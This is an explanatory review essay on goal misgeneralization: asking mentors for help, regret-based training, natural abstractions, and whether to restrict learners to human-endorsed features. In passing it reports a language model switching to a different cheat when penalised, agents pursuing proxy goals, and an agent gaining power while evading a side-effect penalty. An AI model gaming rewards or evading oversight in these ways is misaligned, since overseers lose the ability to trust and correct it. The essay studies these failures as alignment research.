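*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) investigates whether an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes while asking for help less and less often. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

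The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

where π is the mentor's policy, μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe on input x, and L is a constant. In words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

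Even with this assumption, they prove that catastrophe becomes nearly certain in the worst case if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, although the mentor would avoid it. The proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, so it takes around 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

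The 4,096 rules posed the same obstacle, because the answer for one unseen input gives no information about the others. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with limited flexibility. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class allows every combination of answers. In the four-feature example, the VC dimension is 12 for all 4,096 rules, 4 when C is forbidden and 1 for the three single-feature rules.

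If the VC dimension is finite and the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with questions approach zero as T grows. The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight and repeats these steps:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Pick a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and see what action it recommends.
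3. Take that action if the mentor is known to have taken it on a similar input. Otherwise, ask.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

The guarantee takes effect slowly. Ignoring logarithms, the upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of input dimensions. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps with one dimension and over 4 trillion times as many with ten. This is a worst-case limit, so an agent might need fewer questions in practice. The similarity check also has to detect the differences that matter. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels of a CoinRun screen, so an agent that compared pixels would treat the new screen as familiar.

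*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards. In the paper's example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It needs help because it can't find out which is which without risking the bad one. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can earn nearly as much per step as the mentor would while asking for help less and less often.

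### Letting the reward answer

Designers can avoid asking questions if their reward function is already correct. In minimax-regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels. An agent that pursued a proxy goal and did badly on levels where that goal differs from the intended one would therefore not meet this condition.

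The experiments used mazes where a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the agent learned the right goal only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. When no training level had the cheese elsewhere, a method that edits levels could still succeed, but only if its edits could create levels that did.

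The adversary also has to estimate regret accurately. In a task with keys and chests, one version of the method assumed that the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level was the best possible. The agent seldom earned a high reward by chance on distinguishing levels, so the method underestimated the agent's regret there and did worse than ordinary training.

This approach can supply a huge number of answers with less effort than asking a person, so it depends less on narrowing the hypotheses first. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong on distinguishing levels because such levels are so unusual. If the reward favoured the proxy goal on those levels, the adversary would select the ones where the agent pursued the true goal, and training on them would teach the agent to stop pursuing it.

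### Supervisors who can be wrong

All these methods except the cautious ones assume that some person, mentor or reward function can supply the right answer, or that designers know enough about the task to work out which head to trust. The experiments hardly test this assumption, because anyone can see where the coin is in CoinRun, and Trinh and colleagues' mentor had trained on the test levels. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it.

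Occasional random errors are manageable, especially with few questions. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 54% for 12 answers and 90% for two. Asking several people the same question can reduce random errors, but not errors that everyone makes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows how shared errors can defeat the approach. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation available for training. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if the goals diverge in other situations and the training method does not favor some of the agents that perform optimally in training over others.

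An agent may learn to predict an engineer's labels instead of the correct ones, even if all its training labels are correct. If the engineer makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally learns to repeat them.

An ensemble doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one head predicts the correct labels and the other predicts the labels the engineer would give. If the engineer labels the 16 inputs on which the heads disagree most, the correct head scores 0 out of 16 and the other scores 16 out of 16. More labels from the same engineer would only increase confidence in the wrong head.

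The theorem shows that training can produce the wrong agent, but not how likely that is, and it applies only to methods that evaluate agents by their behaviour. Designers can still try to restrict a model's features or inspect its internal activity, but they then have to recognise the right features rather than the right answers.

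## Whether human-endorsed features are the right target for capable learners

Choosing the right features instead of the right answers helps only if people are good judges of features. They probably are for birds and backgrounds, but a more capable learner may detect things that people can't. The argument for keeping such a learner to human-endorsed features has four premises:

1. People can express what they want in features they recognise.
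2. Limiting a learner to those features removes more bad goals than good ones.
3. The limit still holds as the learner becomes more capable.
4. The benefit is worth the lost performance.

### Whether familiar features can express what people want

For most of history, a dying person's heartbeat, breathing and brain activity stopped at nearly the same time, so nobody had to decide which of them "alive" referred to. Mechanical ventilators then let a heart keep beating after the brain permanently stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers had to choose a definition, and they did not all choose the same one.

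Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who tested ACE on CoinRun, calls this model splintering. A feature that works well in one model of the world breaks into several when conditions change or someone adopts a more detailed model. For example, past judgements about who was alive fitted both "the heart is beating" and "the brain is working", and a patient on a ventilator was a distinguishing input. Anyone could have labelled the distinguishing input in CoinRun correctly, but there was no agreed label for the patient, so people had to extend the concept of being alive before they could apply it to such cases.

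Capable learners could make splintering more common, because their actions can create situations nobody has encountered. For example, researchers have tried to limit an agent's side effects by penalising changes in what it could achieve afterwards. This penalty works in typical situations, but in unusual ones an agent may be able to gain power without increasing the penalty much.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives more reason for optimism. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* starts from the idea that only a small summary of a system matters to things far away from it. For instance, a gas contains a huge number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most purposes. According to the hypothesis, human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, even a learner with superhuman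 perception would have concepts close to "bird" and "diamond", and designers could build goals out of them.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one learner's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a variable Λ is a natural latent if

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.

Either observation is enough to work out Λ, and Λ accounts for everything the two have in common. For example, suppose two cameras photograph the same traffic light, each with its own unrelated blur. Either picture shows the colour, and once the colour is known, one picture provides no further information about the other.

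Many situations have no exact natural latent. For example, if two doctors agree on 90% of scans and every combination of their answers sometimes occurs, their answers are clearly related, but neither establishes anything about the other with certainty. According to the paper, the interesting cases usually involve approximate natural latents.

The conditions also depend on the data. In the harder version of Waterbirds, the bird and the background in each photograph both reveal whether the label is "water" or "land". If nothing else links the two, that label is their natural latent. Learners trained on these photographs could therefore converge on a concept that merges birds with their backgrounds, while a person who has seen ducks on lawns has two separate concepts. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, distinguishes the claim that learners converge from this kind of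 mathematical description, so the claim could be true even if the mathematics needs revising.

### Evidence for and against convergence

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nonetheless be read accurately from its network's internal activity. Many became readable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest.

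In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results from a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple classifiers to detect six concepts, such as control of the centre, from the activity in each layer. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but was typically 50% to 65% by the fifteenth of 18 layers. It also dropped by 1 to 12 percentage points when they tested the classifiers on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The deeper layers may still contain the concepts in a form that simple classifiers can't detect, so this is only moderate evidence that the network's decisions depend on something else.

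In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One test takes captioned pictures and finds each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The more these neighbours overlap, the more similarly the two models represent the data. Other tests, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare how the models arrange all the inputs.

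*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score higher on tests of representational similarity by chance. With n inputs, two unrelated networks share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours, or 1% for ten neighbours among 1,001 inputs. For CKA, the chance score is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by n, so it rises with a network's width. Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the score further for deep networks. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance scores by shuffling the pairs of inputs. After they corrected for chance, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared, but the networks' nearest neighbours still overlapped more than chance would predict.

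The correction is now in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that it can remove a trend because of how it handles the best match among layers. For one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that relations among inputs converge but distances do not. Part of its evidence is that networks increasingly agree on the shortest tree of links connecting all the inputs. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

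Some of the similarity may also come from the models' shared design or data rather than from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found a CKA similarity score of 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come from their shared design. Shared data could also make models similar, since most large models learn from photographs, text and code that people produced. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity alone does not establish what networks represent, because they may all have picked up the same spurious correlation.

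Designers also need learners to agree with people, not just with one another. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 vision models to identify objects from filled silhouettes and compared their mistakes with those of ten people. They measured error consistency, which is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that the model and a person are both right or both wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time and people 80%, they should agree on 74% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is 0.5.

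Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those agreed with people as consistently as people agreed with one another. The median consistency of the other 30 was 78% of the human level. With 80 silhouettes and ten observers, the exact ranking is uncertain, but accuracy was clearly a poor guide to whether a model made human mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with distorted images, where people's errors resembled other people's more than almost any model's.

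On this evidence, capable learners probably share many everyday concepts with people but don't always base their decisions on them. Even full agreement about concepts like "bird" and "diamond" would not settle whether human-endorsed features are the right target, because people's values might combine natural abstractions in a way that is not itself a natural abstraction. A learner would then have to be taught how the concepts combine.

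### Whether the limit removes more bad goals than good ones

A restriction can help even if people sometimes choose the wrong feature. In the four-feature example, suppose people keep feature A with probability p and feature B otherwise. The learner then learns either "follow A", which makes no errors, or "follow B", which is wrong on half the inputs, so its average error is (1 − p) × 50%. A learner that picked at random from all 4,096 consistent rules would be wrong on 37.5% of inputs on average, so the restriction does better if p is more than 25%.

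Real learners, though, have inductive biases and don't pick at random. If a learner's bias would lead it to follow A with probability q and B otherwise, the restriction helps only if p is greater than q, that is, if people are better than the learner's bias at picking features that matter.

Human-endorsed features may not be the right target when the learner is better at the task than people are. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chess in which White can attack a weakened king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Most players would endorse attacking the weakened king here because it is generally good advice, but it is wrong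 in this position.

People can also endorse a feature while misunderstanding what it responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models. They showed participants images that strongly activated each feature, then asked them to describe the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence was highest, at 3.68, for DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. But DINOv2 ranked last for how well participants' descriptions agreed with one another, and second to last for how well they matched the images.

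Even a correct list of endorsed features can fail to determine the goal. "Get the coin" and "go to the end wall" both use features that people easily recognise. Knowing which mushroom features mattered also did not determine the reward function. People would recognise both the correct label and the label an engineer would give, and the impossibility result shows that training may fail to distinguish these two targets. Restricting features works best when the bad goals depend on features that people reject and the good ones don't.

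### Whether the limit holds as capability grows

A capable learner may be able to rebuild an excluded feature from permitted ones. Suppose designers exclude a yes/no feature C but allow two others, E and F, and C is "yes" exactly when E and F differ. If E and F are independent and each is "yes" half the time, neither alone provides any information about C, so someone reviewing the features one at a time would have no reason to exclude them. A linear model can't calculate whether E and F differ, but a small neural network can, so the restriction works only for the less capable learner.

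A learner can also combine many weak clues. Suppose each permitted feature matches C 60% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them recovers C much more accurately:

| Permitted features used | Accuracy in recovering C |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Real features overlap, so accuracy would rise more slowly. But designers who wanted to rule this out would have to exclude every feature even weakly connected to C, which might be most of them.

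Training encourages a learner to use a feature outside the permitted set only if that feature helps it fit the data better than the permitted features do, as surgeons' ink marks may. Several experiments have shown related effects in small systems. Concept scores leaked information about other features, a model relied more on earrings after it lost access to hair colour, and a language model switched to a different cheat when researchers penalised the first.

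Designers could instead penalise the output's dependence on C, as Gao and colleagues did with word counts. They would have to measure C, which rules out features that nobody has identified. They would also need a better measure of dependence than correlation. Suppose D is "yes" half the time, independently of C, and a model answers "yes" whenever C and D differ. Its answers have no correlation with C, although C affects every one of them.

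A second worry is that the learner's concepts may become less human as it improves. People reasoning about physical objects tend to treat dents and hollows as filled in. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) found something similar in models that outline objects in images, but the models' agreement with human judgements peaked partway through training. According to *Towards aligned body representations in vision models* (2025), the effect was also stronger in smaller models. This is probably because rough shapes take fewer resources to represent, and a larger or better-trained model can represent more detail. If other human concepts are also shortcuts for a limited brain, capable learners will have less need for them.

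The four models that beat people on silhouettes and still made human-like errors were all frontier commercial models, but many closely related models did not do both. Capability alone therefore doesn't determine how human a model's features are, and training can make a difference. But a restriction's success on a small model is weak evidence that it will work on a much larger one.

### Whether the lost performance is worth it

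Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on standard image tests, but people do well on most of these tests, so the features people use must be nearly sufficient for them. The drop could be much larger on tasks where machines have found useful patterns that people had missed.

Schut and colleagues looked for such patterns in AlphaZero. They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For each position they studied, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for the direction with the smallest total weight that satisfied

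v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. (They reversed the inequality for concepts that a plan was meant to avoid.) To find difficult ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker.

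They then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from a few examples and apply it to new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A concept was new if it was easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on human ones. This test removed 27.1% of those left, so fewer than 2% of the candidates survived.

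Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
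| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters might also simply have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

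In one puzzle that shows what the grandmasters were missing, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on the natural square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king, and White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

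A version of AlphaZero that followed only established human principles would probably miss such plans, but the study did not train one, so it can't show how much weaker that version would be. In medicine, limiting models to signals that doctors already use would rule out predicting heart risk from photographs of the retina.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some non-robust features may be artefacts that are useful once people understand them. He compared them to lens flare, the bright streaks that appear in a photograph when light scatters inside the camera. People can mistake the streaks for objects, but those who know how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun is. A non-robust feature might similarly come from the interaction between a network and real patterns in its data, in which case discarding it would waste information and relying on it without understanding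 it would be risky.

Lens flare is safe to use because optics explains when it appears. Researchers have no comparable theory for most non-robust features, so Buckner's argument is a better reason to study them than to trust them. Whether the performance lost by excluding these features is acceptable depends on the task. A few missed wins at chess matter very little, but in medicine, patients could die if excluding the features leads to missed diagnoses, or if using them makes a diagnostic system fail when a hospital buys a new scanner.

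### Restricting the goal but not the knowledge

AlphaZero suggests a compromise. Its concepts may be alien, but the rules of chess define what counts as winning, and everyone accepts them. Designers could apply the same division elsewhere by letting a system use any feature to predict what will happen, and only human-endorsed features to judge whether the outcome is good. The system would choose the action with the highest value of

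E[ R(φ(outcome)) | everything observed, action ]

where φ extracts the endorsed features of an outcome, such as whether the patient survives, and R scores them. Every available feature can inform the prediction, but only φ affects what the system is trying to achieve.

The main reason to restrict a learner's goals, but not its predictive features, to what humans endorse is that errors become less dangerous. If a hidden pattern in a scan stops predicting survival, the system will choose worse treatments, but it will still be trying to keep patients alive. A CoinRun agent that skilfully runs past the coin is competent but pursues the wrong goal. People already accept this division in medicine, where regulators may approve a drug that trials show works even if nobody fully understands its mechanism.

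However, the division has to be built into the system, because CoinRun showed that a correct reward is not enough to create it. A planner that explicitly scores predicted outcomes would avoid the CoinRun agent's failure, as long as φ works. But a powerful planner searches through many possible outcomes and tends to find any that φ misjudges, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. Robustness therefore matters most in φ. It may also involve a smaller trade-off there, since recognising that a patient has survived takes less information than predicting it.

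The approach suits some tasks better than others. In a bail decision, many people object to the use of certain information even if it makes predictions more accurate, because they also care about the reasons for the decision. An endorsed outcome can also stop having one clear meaning, as "the patient survives" did after ventilators were introduced.

### Teaching people the machine's concepts

The grandmasters' improvement supports another option, which is to expand the set of features people can endorse. If people can learn a machine's concept, they can judge it on its merits instead of rejecting it as unfamiliar. This would directly address the performance lost by restricting features, and it might help people notice when a concept is about to splinter.

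Training for features that people can learn might not require less capable models. Colin and colleagues asked participants to click on the part of a new image where they expected a feature to respond. On their scale, 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. An ordinary supervised model scored 86, while four more recent general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 79.7. But across the six models, these scores did not correlate with performance on any of the benchmarks they examined. DINOv3, whose training encourages features that respond to small regions, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for DINOv2. Six models are too few to rule out a trade-off, but the results are a reason for designers to try training for such features.

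Teaching is slow, though. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles to study three or four concepts, and the researchers had already discarded almost all the candidate concepts. The method also selects concepts that are easy to teach, so it provides little evidence about the rest. A player can also learn a concept without endorsing it. One grandmaster called a pawn advance in AlphaZero's plan "not natural" even after following the analysis. Chess players can settle such doubts by playing out the game, but in many other fields nobody can check so easily whether an unfamiliar concept is sound.

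### Judging features by how they hold up

Designers could also ignore familiarity and ask whether a feature keeps predicting the answer when conditions change. For a feature f, the test is whether

P(answer | f, environment) is the same in every environment

where the environments might be hospitals, cameras or countries. This test would reject snow as a sign of wolves as soon as someone photographed a husky in the snow. It could accept an unnamed pattern in the retina if the pattern kept its meaning across hospitals and cameras. Unlike human endorsement, it directly measures the property that makes a core feature useful, and it can correct people who endorse the wrong feature.

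The number of environments matters more as learners become more capable. If each spurious feature has a 50% chance of passing the test in each new environment, independently of the others, about 31 out of 1,000 would be expected to pass in all five of five environments, but only 0.03 in all 15 of 15. A learner that can compute a million spurious features would need about ten more environments to keep the expected number that low. This is manageable if the environments are independent, but five hospitals that all insert chest drains provide little more information than one. Similarly, the end wall in CoinRun would have passed the test in every training level.

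Stability also can't replace people's judgement about which features are fair to use, since the race signal in chest X-rays is stable too.

### Keeping the ambiguity and asking

A learner that keeps several hypotheses about what people want doesn't need them to approve its features in advance. It can use its most accurate features for prediction and ask people when the hypotheses imply different actions. Of the four approaches, only this one deals directly with splintering, because it lets people extend a concept when they meet a new case instead of having to foresee every case.

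A capable learner should distinguish cases where people have a preference but haven't stated it clearly from cases their concepts don't cover. A single answer may settle an unclear preference. When people's concepts don't cover the case, different people may give different answers, or the same person may change their mind after reflection, so a learner that treated the first answer as final would lock in an arbitrary choice. It would do better to present the consequences of each interpretation, choose reversible actions in the meantime, and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to make it.

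Asking people questions has the same limits here as in existing methods, including the risk that the person answering shares the error the question was meant to expose. Restricting the goal makes asking easier because it leaves fewer interpretations to distinguish. For learners that know more than their supervisors, combining the two approaches currently has the strongest case.

### Evidence that would decide between them

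A good test of convergence would use data little influenced by human choices, such as seismic recordings or raw satellite measurements. If networks of different designs still learned the concepts that scientists use, and larger networks did so more reliably, people could trust familiar features more. If the networks converged on concepts that scientists lacked, teaching people those concepts would become more important.

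Researchers could test whether exclusion works at scale by excluding the same feature from a series of increasingly large models. After training, they would change only that feature, measure how much the outputs changed, and check whether the models had rebuilt it from the permitted features. If the models' dependence on the feature rose steadily with size, that would count strongly against relying on exclusion. If they did not rebuild it even when doing so would have improved their accuracy, the worry that exclusion fails in larger models would be mostly theoretical.

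To support restricting only the goal, researchers would need to compare an unrestricted agent, one limited to endorsed features throughout, and one limited to them only in how it scores outcomes. They would then break some of the hidden patterns that the agents had relied on. If the third agent became less skilful but kept pursuing the right outcome, restricting only the goal would have worked. If it pursued something else, designers would need to restrict its knowledge as well, or find a more robust way to measure outcomes.

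Researchers could choose fields where later evidence has shown which features were reliable, and ask people who don't know the results to endorse or reject those features. They could compare these choices with a model's inductive bias and with a test of stability across environments. To study teaching, they could repeat the grandmaster study with a control group that spends the same time on unrelated positions. They could then ask both groups to predict where AlphaZero's plan would fail, since someone who can predict a concept's failures is much better placed to endorse it than someone who has only learned to copy its successes.
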